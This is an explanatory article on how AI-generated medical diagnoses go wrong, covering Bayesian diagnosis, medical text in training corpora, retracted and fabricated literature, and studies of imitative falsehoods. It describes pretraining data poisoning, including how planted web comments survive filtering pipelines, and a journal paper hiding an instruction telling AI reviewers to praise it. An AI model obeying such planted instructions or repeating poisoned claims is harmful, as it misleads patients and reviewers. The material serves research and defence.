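# AI-generated medical diagnoses and unreliable medical text: how errors and quack diagnoses arise, spread and can be prevented

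## What a diagnosis is and how language models produce one

An AI-generated medical diagnosis is a computer program's statement of which condition explains a person's symptoms. Programs have made such diagnoses since the 1970s, but since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, more and more of them have come from language models, which developers train to predict text and which can then answer questions in ordinary language. A language model learns medicine from whatever text its developers collected, which ranges from journals and clinical guidelines to wellness blogs, forum posts, retracted papers and advertising. Some of this text is false, and a model trained on a web page can repeat its false claims in an answer that a patient or doctor then acts on.

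### Diagnosis as a process

A clinician starts with the history, which is the patient's account of the complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family, and then examines the body. The clinician then draws up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the findings. The ranking depends on danger as well as likelihood, so a clinician may rule out an improbable condition first because missing it could kill the patient. Tests then move conditions up or down the list. Treatment also tests the diagnosis, since a patient's failure to improve is a reason to reconsider it. Many diagnoses stay provisional for weeks.

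Bayes' rule describes how far a test result should move a probability. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of the condition before the test, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result in people who have the condition, divided by its probability in people who do not. In an invented example, 10 of 100 patients with a swollen calf have a blood clot in the leg, so the prior odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. A blood test comes back positive in 90% of people with a clot and in 10% of people without one, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/10 = 9. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 1/9 × 9 = 1, which is a probability of 50%. Counting patients gives the same result, since 9 of the 10 with a clot and 9 of the 90 without one test positive.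 A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 10/90, or 1/9, and lowers the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1%.

The same positive result implies a much lower probability of disease when the condition is rare. If only one patient in 100 has a clot, the result raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:11, which is still a probability of only about 8%. Bad medical text can distort either the prior or the likelihood ratio. A forum full of people with a rare disease makes the disease look common, which inflates the prior. A web page that presents tiredness as a distinctive sign of a disorder inflates the likelihood ratio, because tiredness also occurs in many other illnesses and in many healthy people.

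### How a language model produces an answer

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. The developers assemble a collection of text, called the training corpus, and the model learns by predicting it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's many billions of internal numbers to reduce that penalty slightly.

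That penalty does not depend on whether a sentence is true. A model that correctly predicts a seller's false claim scores as well as one that correctly predicts a line from a textbook. But the model learns which claims go with which kind of writing, so it continues the opening of a guideline differently from the opening of a sales page.

In post-training, the next stage, developers give the model examples of good answers, collect ratings of its answers, and train it further to make highly rated answers more probable. This turns a predictor of web text into an assistant that asks about symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor. It changes which parts of the learned material the model tends to produce, but probably leaves much of the rest in place. *Generative AI in consumer health*, a short narrative review by Tilton, Caplan and Cole (2025), calls the content such models produce "probabilistic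 and not authoritative".

When someone asks a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token from the whole conversation so far. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A differential diagnosis is generated the same way, so the randomness can produce a different list when the same question is asked again. Many current models first write out a long stretch of reasoning, where they may compare the findings with one condition after another, and this can improve the answer. But unless a separate calculation produced it, a phrase such as "80% likely" is predicted text like the words around it, not the output of Bayes' rule.

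Many systems add retrieval, in which software fetches documents when a question is asked and places them in the model's input for the answer to draw on. Retrieval doesn't change the model's internal numbers, but it can bring in findings that appeared after pretraining ended, and it gives the reader citations to check. In AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at the University of California San Diego Health, describes consumer chatbots with web search as a "better entry portal into web search" that gives the user an executive summary instead of 10 to 30 links, though the summary depends on the linked sources.

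Other services restrict what the software may fetch. One is OpenEvidence, an American company whose product answers clinicians' questions. In a March press release, OpenEvidence (2026) listed the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the Cochrane Library among the partners whose content it uses. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave the service 150 standardized prompts and examined all 4,979 citations it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. They did not test whether the references support the clinical claims attached to them, which matters more to a patient.

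A chatbot works with less information than a clinician does. A user who types in symptoms supplies part of a medical history and usually no examination findings. The model can ask questions and recommend a test, but it gets the result only if the user reports it.

### Three sources of a wrong answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a mail-order hair test can detect a food intolerance. The right answer is no, but a model might answer yes for any of three reasons.

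The model may have learned the claim from its training data. If that data held many pages from companies that sell hair tests and few pages that examined the tests, "yes" may be the more probable continuation. In that case, the false text influenced the model months or years before anyone asked the question.

False claims may instead come from the model's input. The search step may fetch a seller's page, or the user may paste in the laboratory's leaflet or write that a hair test has already shown an intolerance to wheat. A model that learned nothing false about hair tests in training can still repeat these claims.

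A model can also hallucinate, producing a fluent statement that no source supports. It may cite a nonexistent study with a plausible title and journal. Tilton and colleagues list fabricated references and non-existent studies among the forms of hallucination. Hallucination can also occur with retrieval switched on, when the answer attributes to a real document something that the document does not contain.

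The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Cleaning the training corpus won't stop the search step from fetching a bad page tomorrow, and a list of trusted sites won't remove a false claim the model has already learned. The wrong sentence may read the same in all three cases, so to trace it, an investigator needs the training corpus, a record of what the system retrieved, or an experiment that changes one of these and holds the others fixed. Some wrong diagnoses don't begin with a false statement. If a user leaves out a decisive symptom, or the model combines sound facts badly, the answer can be wrong even though every sentence of medical background in it is true.

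### Quack diagnoses and their neighbors

A quack diagnosis is a diagnostic label that someone offers as medical fact without credible evidence that the condition exists or that the method used can detect it. For example, endocrinologists have found no good evidence for "adrenal fatigue", the idea that long stress wears out the adrenal glands and leaves a person exhausted. Food intolerances are real, but hair tests do not detect them. In Bayes' rule, a useless test has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that it comes back positive as often in people without the condition as in people with it, so the result does not change the odds that a person has the condition.

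The definition concerns only the label and the evidence for it. The patient's symptoms may be severe and have another cause, and whoever offers the label may be honest. The label must also be offered "as medical fact". A researcher who proposes a new syndrome and explains how to test for it has not made a quack diagnosis, but a clinic that sells treatment for the same syndrome the next month may well be making one.

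A contested diagnosis is a label on which qualified clinicians and researchers still disagree. For example, the World Health Organization included gaming disorder in its classification of diseases, but some researchers objected that the evidence was too weak. An honest answer about a contested diagnosis includes this disagreement. A system that treats every such label as quackery also gives wrong answers, which harm patients whose illnesses medicine does not yet understand.

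An outdated diagnosis was once standard and has since lost that standing. In 2017 the main American heart associations lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, so a reading of 135/85 that American doctors had called normal or borderline became hypertension. Text from before that year remains online, and it was correct when its authors wrote it. (European societies kept 140/90, which shows how easily "outdated" in one country shades into "contested" between two.)

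In an ordinary mistake, the condition is real and the method is sound, but the diagnosis is wrong for the patient, as when a doctor mistakes a heart attack for indigestion. Doctors make such mistakes, and so do models trained on excellent sources. A count of wrong AI diagnoses that doesn't separate these mistakes from errors caused by unreliable text therefore cannot show how much harm that text does.

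### Who uses these systems

The largest group of users is the public, through general chatbots. OpenAI estimates from its own analysis of de-identified conversations that over 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week. In a report from the same month, covered in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), OpenAI says that more than 40 million people ask such questions each day and that these account for over 5% of all messages. Both sets of figures include far more than diagnosis. Users also ask about medical bills and appeals against insurers, and 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week concern health insurance.

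Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. It found that 25% of adults ever use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand laboratory results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Overall, 34% use them for at least one of eight health reasons, and only 5% of those users call the information not too helpful or not at all helpful. These ratings measure satisfaction rather than accuracy, since people may be satisfied with a wrong diagnosis.

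Other independent polls gave similar results. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found in June that 29% of adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. AP reports a Gallup poll from late 2025 in which roughly a quarter had done so in the past 30 days. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports a much higher share from OpenAI's own survey, three in five US adults within three months. OpenAI asked about using AI tools "for their health or healthcare", and that broad wording may explain part of the gap. The independent polls agree with one another and deserve more weight.

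YouGov found that 8% of Americans turn to AI first for health information, while 24% start with a search engine and 22% with a health professional. Companies are nonetheless building AI products for this purpose. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and TechTarget's *73% of patients ask docs for health info* lists it alongside Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare and Amazon One Medical's Health AI assistant. All three let users upload medical records, which give the model a fuller history than a typed description of symptoms.

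Clinicians mostly use different tools: reference services that answer questions from the medical literature, and clinical decision support software, which gives suggestions about a particular patient. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. It found that 72% use AI for at least one task. Its headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers. The most common task was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Assistive diagnosis was at 17%, up from 12%. The survey covers all types of AI, so some of that 17% will be image-reading software rather than language models.

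OpenEvidence supplies the most detailed record of what clinicians ask. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* describes a *JAMA* study of 271 million queries, which found that monthly users grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, when the average user asked 39.5 questions a month. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of physicians' queries, and treatment and management for 33.1%. If the physicians' share held for all users, that would come to nearly four million diagnostic questions a month. The company provided the data, and three of the co-authors work for it. Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with the company's claim in March that a majority of practicing US physicians use the service daily, since the average active user asks little more than one question a day.

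Use of OpenEvidence has kept rising. Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports more than 42 million queries in September, but notes that these are questions, not separate patients. This mainly describes American practice, because OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union and the United Kingdom this year, citing the EU's AI Act, as Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) notes. The questions can bear directly on diagnosis. For example, one doctor used the service to confirm that a suspected spinal fracture called for a CT scan rather than an X-ray, according to an NBC News report relayed by Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*.

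When doctors who use AI see patients who also use it, the doctors often do not know that the patients do. In the AMA survey, 30% of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients had told them so, and 29% said that no patient had ever mentioned it.

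## Where the medical text in training data comes from

As in the hair-test example, a model may learn a false claim when the pages that repeat it outnumber those that refute it. Developers build training corpora largely from web pages and add journals, books, computer code and text written by other models.

### Reviewed sources and the open web

Medical journals and clinical guidelines supply the most carefully checked text. Journals normally ask other researchers to critique a paper before publishing it, and guideline panels weigh many such papers before a professional body approves their advice. The US National Library of Medicine runs PubMed, an index with abstracts from thousands of journals, and PubMed Central, an archive with the full text of many articles.

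This literature is small compared with the amount of text used to train models. Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet*, put PubMed at about 10 billion tokens. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text for its flagship model, so one copy of PubMed would make up less than 0.1% of that text. A developer can repeat good sources or give them extra weight, but most of the text must still come from elsewhere.

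Much of the medical text in training data comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organization that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. No editor oversees the collection as a whole, so it includes hospital patient leaflets alongside supplement shops and forum threads about chemotherapy. Felipe and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words used in medical and non-medical documents, then ran it over SlimPajama, an open corpus of 627 billion tokens from Common Crawl, Wikipedia, books and other sources. About 4% of the corpus, or 25.1 billion tokens, was clearly medical. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) used a different method on 24 trillion tokens of web text and labeled 433 billion of them (1.8%) medical. If current commercial corpora hold a similar share, they contain well over 100 billion tokens of medical text, and PubMed can account for only a small part of that unless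 developers repeat it many times.

Some corpora contain far more reviewed text because their makers chose to include it. The research group EleutherAI assembled The Pile in 2020 from 22 collections, including PubMed abstracts and PubMed Central. These two supply most of the medical concepts in the corpus, according to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Another corpus, SlimPajama, has no PubMed collection, so a model trained on it can learn medicine from very different text than a model of the same size trained on The Pile.

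Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, measured how often open corpora support 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. For each claim, they searched for documents in which two keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", appeared within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, then classified a sample of up to 100 of these documents as supporting the claim, opposing it or neither, and the researchers extrapolated to the whole corpus. The table gives some of their results for Dolma, an open corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. The percentages exclude documents that took no side.

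| Claim | Share of documents taking a side that support it | Estimated supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID-19 | 30% | 27,000 |
| Gerson therapy (a juice diet with coffee enemas) treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 |
| 5G causes COVID-19 | 13% | 7,000 |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| Chelation (drugs that remove metals from the body) treats autism | 23% | 990 |
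| Magnet therapy relieves arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

The two claims with 330 supporting documents differ most in how many people have argued against them. Journalists and doctors have refuted the microchip story so often that only 4% of the documents that take a side support it. Few people have refuted magnet therapy for arthritis, so two-thirds of the documents that take a side support it. Many quack diagnoses have probably drawn few refutations too, because the people who write about an obscure test are often the people who sell it.

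These figures are rough because the samples were small, a language model sorted the documents, and many documents were too poor in quality to classify. The researchers also chose the claims because they were disputed, so the percentages don't measure the share of all medical text that is false. The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective, yet 17% of the Dolma documents that took a side on that statement opposed it, mostly by describing personal experiences.

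Support for the disputed claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, with very little from peer-reviewed research. Jia and colleagues also found medical language that journals rarely contain, so training only on journals would miss much of it. For example, patient forums supplied 56% of the sampled documents in which "BM" meant breast milk. Hospital notes, the text closest to real diagnosis, are mostly private and hardly appear in these corpora. The abbreviation "AVSS" ("afebrile, vital signs stable") occurs 10,766 times in one collection of hospital discharge notes, but only about 12 documents in Dolma use it in that sense.

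Forums may also be more accurate than their reputation suggests. Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, analyzed 133,813 posts from 24 Reddit communities about breast, lung, colon and prostate cancer. They tested 21 language models against the judgments of cancer specialists and counted a post as misinformation only when the best models agreed. They flagged 1,730 posts, or 1.29%, most often for unproven or alternative treatments. Nearly half of the flagged posts both asked for and offered information, and some questioned the claim they repeated.

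The true rate could be higher or lower than 1.29%. Requiring classifiers to agree misses some false posts, but when false posts are this rare, even a small rate of false alarms can make up a sizeable part of the total. The researchers had also discarded posts that users or moderators had removed, which may have included some of the worst. The sample came from cancer forums, where members often have a doctor and a confirmed diagnosis, so the rate may not apply to forums about unexplained fatigue or food intolerance. No comparable figure exists for the medical part of a whole training corpus.

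### From web page to training text

Developers discard most of what a crawler collects. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed reader comments through the steps that turn web pages into training text. They were studying data poisoning, in which someone places harmful text where a training corpus will pick it up, and they also trained small models on such text. To follow the comments, they replaced those on stored Common Crawl pages with short passages of their own, averaging 37.5 words, and processed the pages with the tools behind Dolma 3, the corpus for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They altered no live websites.

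Common Crawl's software stores the code that a server returns for each page but does not run the scripts in it. Some sites are missing from the collection because they block crawlers. Graf and colleagues found reader comments on 3.4% of the 181,857 stored pages they scanned.

**Text extraction.** Another program strips out menus, layout and boilerplate and keeps what looks like the main text. The inserted comments survived this step 71.9% of the time. Automated advertising did not survive, because an ad network fills its slots only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Among more than a million ad slots in the stored pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement. But a clinic's own website and an article paid for by a supplement company are both ordinary page text. The researchers left such sponsored articles out of their count of ads.

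**Rule-based filters** drop pages from blocked addresses, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with odd word lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition. Only 28.8% of the pages with inserted comments passed. Such rules can also remove useful medical text. Jia and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of C4, another open corpus, which found that filtering had disproportionately excluded certain groups of content, some of them about health.

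Dolma 3's language filter keeps a page only if a classifier gives it a probability above 65% of being English and the page contains at least two common English function words. Of the pages that remained after earlier steps, 40.4% passed. Developers of multilingual models set this filter differently.

A quality classifier, which is a small, fast program, scores each remaining page, and the pipeline keeps those above a cutoff that depends on the page's topic. In this pipeline, 47.1% of the scored pages passed.

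**Deduplication** removes repeated copies of the same document. It made no difference to the inserted comments. If hundreds of sites have copied a press release, deduplication can remove all but one copy, but it leaves a false claim that hundreds of people have put in their own words. It also works imperfectly, since Jia and colleagues found many duplicates in the finished corpora they searched.

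Multiplying the three filter rates gives the share of pages that pass them all:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

The chance that a crawled page has comments, that an inserted comment survives extraction, and that the page then survives filtering is therefore:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but its step-by-step figures work out to 0.13%. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so someone who could write in every comment section would reach more documents than someone who could rewrite all of Wikipedia.

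The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. If the filters discard most other pages too, the commented pages would make up more than 0.13% of the finished corpus. However, the estimate assumes that the attacker can post on every page with comments. In the researchers' separate tally of comment software, only about 23% of such pages let a visitor post without creating an account. The result also depends on one pipeline, and a commercial developer may use stricter filters or remove all comments.

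False medical text can enter the corpus this way without an attacker. Pages with their original comments passed the filters slightly more often than pages with planted ones, at 7.2%. If a reader writes under a parenting blog that chelation cured her nephew's autism, her comment has about the same chance of entering the corpus as a planted one.

### What a quality score measures

"Quality" in these pipelines refers to how a page reads. Nobody can check billions of pages for accuracy, so developers train the classifier on a substitute, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value. The classifier learns which words and phrases are typical of the preferred pages, and it has no evidence of whether a sentence is true. It removes spam and gibberish well enough, but a fluent, well-organized article on how to recognize adrenal fatigue, which is not an accepted diagnosis, has many of the same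 features as one on an underactive thyroid.

Graf and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4.1 write a casual comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, and inserted it into a page whose quality score was nearly 300 times the cutoff for its topic. The score applies to the whole document, so a short comment barely affects it, and a bad comment can enter the corpus as part of a good article. Another of their test claims, that raw pork is safe to eat, would be dangerous if a model repeated it.

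A larger model can judge a page more carefully than a word-based classifier, but checking facts remains difficult. Felipe and colleagues used Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter Meta model from 2024, to rate their medical documents from 1 to 5 for relevance, "precision and factual detail" and safety. It gave 68% of the texts the top mark for precision and factual detail. Three clinicians checked the ratings on 60 of the documents but skipped this category because they could not judge it consistently without reference material. So nobody established whether the detailed texts were accurate, and a page can give exact doses for a useless remedy. The clinicians' ratings matched Llama's less clearly on safety than on relevance, and Llama missed a few texts that another rater had marked as unsafe. A newer model might do better, but it would also need something to check the claims against.

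*Essential-Web v1.0* reports that filtering its medical text more strictly, with a widely used quality classifier, reduced it from 433 billion tokens to 205 billion. The smaller set may well contain fewer crank pages, since many of them are badly written. It probably also contains less writing by patients, which is often just as rough but may be accurate.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase paragraphs in the style of Wikipedia. Rewriting almost eliminated crude insertions, with strings of random characters surviving in 1.2% of documents and verbatim repetitions of a question in 1.0%. But claims in normal sentences that one brand or product is better than a rival, including one COVID-19 vaccine over another, survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. The rate for false claims about disease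 could differ. A claim that survives reads like an encyclopedia entry, without the spelling mistakes or sales talk that might have marked it as doubtful.

### Errors in the reviewed literature

Journals rarely support disputed claims, which suggests that reviewed text is much safer than the open web. But reviewed text still contains false findings, and some of the worst claims on the open web came from it. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The journal retracted it in 2010. A retraction adds a notice to the journal's own page, but it doesn't change copies on other sites or blog posts that cite the paper. A corpus that included the paper before the retraction contains it without any warning.

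Paper mills, businesses that write fraudulent papers and sell places on the list of authors, have added to the problem. The publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023, many with signs of such organized fraud. One common sign is the "tortured phrase", which appears when software swaps words for synonyms to get past plagiarism checks. Retraction Watch, a news site that reports on withdrawn research, describes a paper about detecting plaques in the heart's arteries in which heart failure became "cardiovascular breakdown" and magnetic resonance became "attractive resonance". Training on such a paper exposes a model to terms that no doctor uses, though a few such papers would have little effect beside the thousands that use the normal terms.

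Predatory journals charge authors a fee and publish almost anything. A mathematics educator, tired of their invitations to submit, sent the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* a nonsensical ChatGPT-written manuscript on pregnant women's cravings for prime numbers, and the journal published it. The article has the abstract, headings and references of a real study, so a text filter could classify it as one.

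Preprints are papers that authors post online before peer review. They let other researchers see results months earlier, but they contain whatever errors review would have caught. In July 2021 the preprint server Research Square withdrew a study that had reported a large fall in COVID-19 deaths with ivermectin, after critics found copied text and implausible patient data. The study had been online for eight months by then, and many people had cited it. Preprints can also be deliberate fabrications, like those researchers posted about bixonimania, an eye disease they had made up.

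Invented references have become more common in journals that do review their papers. Retraction Watch reports an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million papers indexed in PubMed. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a study that does not exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest increase came in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread. A paper with one invented reference may still report sound results, but the training data of any model trained on it will include a nonexistent study cited in the same form as real ones.

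Reviewers' use of language models has created another weakness in peer review. A biomedical engineering journal published a paper that contained a hidden instruction telling any AI reviewer to give it a good review. The publisher has since retracted the paper.

### Medicine that was once standard

Training data also contains outdated medicine from good sources, such as the old blood pressure threshold. The best-studied example in language models is race-based medicine, which adjusts a diagnosis or treatment to the patient's race as if race were a biological measurement.

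One such rule affected estimates of kidney function. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. An equation that American laboratories used widely from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, so an estimate of 18 became 20.9. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so the multiplier could delay that start for a Black patient. In 2021 the leading American kidney organizations recommended an equation without race, but more than a decade of papers and teaching notes still contain the old one. A quality classifier is unlikely to reject them, since they are well written and come from good sources. Their date is the only sign that they are outdated, and extraction often separates it from the text.

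In 2023 Omiye and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions about race and medicine, five times each. All four models gave some race-based answers. These included false claims about racial differences in lung capacity and pain thresholds, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Same child, different risk*. The developers have since replaced all four models.

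Wang and colleagues tested seven newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Thinking, GLM-4.7, Grok-4.1 and Qwen-3.5 Plus. They described two ten-year-olds who differed in a single characteristic, such as race or family income, and asked which was more likely to become obese. Most models chose the Black or Hispanic child over the white child in most versions of the question. These answers have more basis than the old claims about lungs, because obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States. But the prompts stated that all other conditions were equal, so a model that still picks a child by race may be treating a difference in living conditions as a difference in biology.

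This was not a repeat of the 2023 test, so it cannot show whether newer models still give the debunked answers about lungs and pain. It also does not establish where the bias came from. The models might have learned it from outdated medical text, accurate population statistics or ordinary prejudice on the web. A researcher would need to search the training corpora to distinguish between these sources.

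### What developers disclose

Outside researchers cannot search the training corpora of current commercial models. Open corpora, such as Dolma, C4 and The Pile, were used to train research models or models that companies replaced long ago, and C4 predates COVID-19. For current commercial models, the main public record is a summary that the European Union's AI Act requires. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries.

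OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, private datasets from other companies, text generated by its earlier models and material that professionals wrote for it. The crawled sites include academic and research repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". OpenAI may also train on ChatGPT conversations, many of which are about health, if users' privacy settings allow it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text from sources such as Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, licensed datasets and printed works. It also mentions reference, document-sharing and mathematics sites.

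Neither document mentions medicine, so a reader cannot learn how much of PubMed the training data included, whether the developers removed retracted papers, or whether they kept text from health forums and supplement shops. OpenAI says that it filtered its data "for quality and safety", but does not explain how it measured quality or whether any filter checked for accuracy.

Other companies disclose no more. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, an Irish research group that examines AI companies' disclosures, found that no provider named the specific websites it crawls. The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic under California's own disclosure law were also general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

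Both companies use Common Crawl, so they probably collected many of the same pages that Jia and colleagues found in open corpora, but nobody outside the companies can tell which pages their filters kept. AIAL notes that most providers don't state which version of Common Crawl they used. Common Crawl publishes a new version every month or two, so without knowing the version, a researcher can't check whether a particular false page was available to the developer.

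## How false medical text changes what a model says

A model may or may not repeat a false page from its training corpus, depending on what else the corpus contains on the subject, how the user words the question and what the developers did in post-training. Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model with and without a given page, so most of the evidence comes from smaller models that researchers trained on text they chose.

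### Imitative falsehoods

A model may give a false answer because it has learned too little from its training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct figure is 152,643). A model may also give a false answer because people often wrote it, which gives it a high probability in the training text. The paper calls this an imitative falsehood. More training on the same text should improve the model's multiplication but make imitative falsehoods more likely.

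TruthfulQA measures the problem with 817 short questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories including health. GPT-3 replied that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. The best model tested was the version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Even with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, it avoided false statements on only 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

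Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth of its size. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Imitation of popular misconceptions is a more likely explanation than the odd phrasing of the questions, because larger models did better on control questions that had the same phrasing but no popular misconception behind them.

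Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the 58% doesn't show how often the model would be truthful on ordinary questions. The figure also counts "no comment" as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative. Developers have since replaced all the models tested, most of which had no post-training. They later ran the test on newer models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. *TruthfulQA* is now mainly useful as evidence of how models behave when they are trained only to predict text.

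According to the review *Generative AI and health misinformation*, models that repeat a familiar false story, such as one about an alternative cancer treatment, often add a causal explanation in scientific-sounding language. Web pages from sellers of a quack diagnosis supply symptoms, a mechanism and a test, so a model that imitates these pages can describe the condition as fully as a real disease.

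### Learning which sources are reliable

A model could do better than repeat the most common claim if training also taught it which kinds of source to rely on. Nobody labels the sources, but training can pick up which ones are reliable because a reliable page helps to predict many other documents. A Wikipedia article, for example, helps much more than a post on the anonymous message board 4chan.

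Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model changes how it learns in response to this difference. They used the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model, and gave famous people random aliases. Some training lines stated whom an alias stood for, and each began with one of two random strings that acted as source labels. Lines with the first label were always right, and lines with the second were always wrong. For example, if a line with the first label stated that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the questions and answers about xyz elsewhere in the training data fitted Cleopatra.

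The researchers then trained the model on lines about new aliases, this time without questions and answers, so the label was the only clue to whether a line was right. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their lines had carried the reliable label. The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

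However, the filter is imperfect, and in the first stage the model also learned some of the content with the unreliable label. In one test, it did better on lines with a label it had never seen than on lines with the reliable label, and the researchers could not explain why.

On the web, the label might be a journal's name or a style of writing. But training rewards a model for learning from text that helps it predict other text, whether or not that text is true. If 500 clinics copy the same list of symptoms for adrenal fatigue, each page is very useful for predicting the other 499, so a model could learn to absorb such pages readily.

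*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes how reliability on one subject could carry over to another. Writers who are usually truthful also tend to write formally and agree on many facts, so a model can represent them as a single type of writer, or persona. The question then determines which persona the model uses to answer.

To test this, they fine-tuned Alpaca, a small 2023 assistant from Stanford, by training it further on correct answers to 80% of the *TruthfulQA* questions. They then tested it on the other 20%, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. When they fine-tuned on false answers instead, the share fell to 10%. A correct answer about blood types contains nothing about the climate, so the training must have changed something more general. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia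 did not produce a similar gain.

Part of the gain may come from the test itself, since many of its questions rest on a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a second set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers had a larger effect, lowering the score to 31%.

Joshi and colleagues also trained tiny models from scratch on equations written by invented sources. The models could generalize about truthfulness if the same sources were right about most operations, but not reliably if each source was right about a different set. Medical text contains both patterns. Major journals are fairly dependable across many diseases, but a clinic's website may describe high blood pressure correctly and also sell a test for adrenal fatigue.

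### A simple mixture model

A short equation can combine imitation with differences between sources. Suppose that the probability of a diagnosis in a model's answer is an average over types of source:

p(diagnosis | question) = Σ w(source type | question) × p(diagnosis | source type)

The sum runs over all source types. The weight w is the share of the answer to this question that comes from one source type, and the weights add up to 1. The last term is the probability that an answer to the question in text of that type would be that diagnosis.

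Take two source types and some invented numbers. For a question about tiredness, a quack label has a probability of 0.1% in clinical text and 30% in wellness text. If wellness text has a weight of 2%, the label's probability in the answer is:

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.30 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

If wellness text has a weight of 40%, it becomes:

0.60 × 0.001 + 0.40 × 0.30 ≈ 0.12, or 12%

The label is now about 17 times as likely, although neither kind of text has changed.

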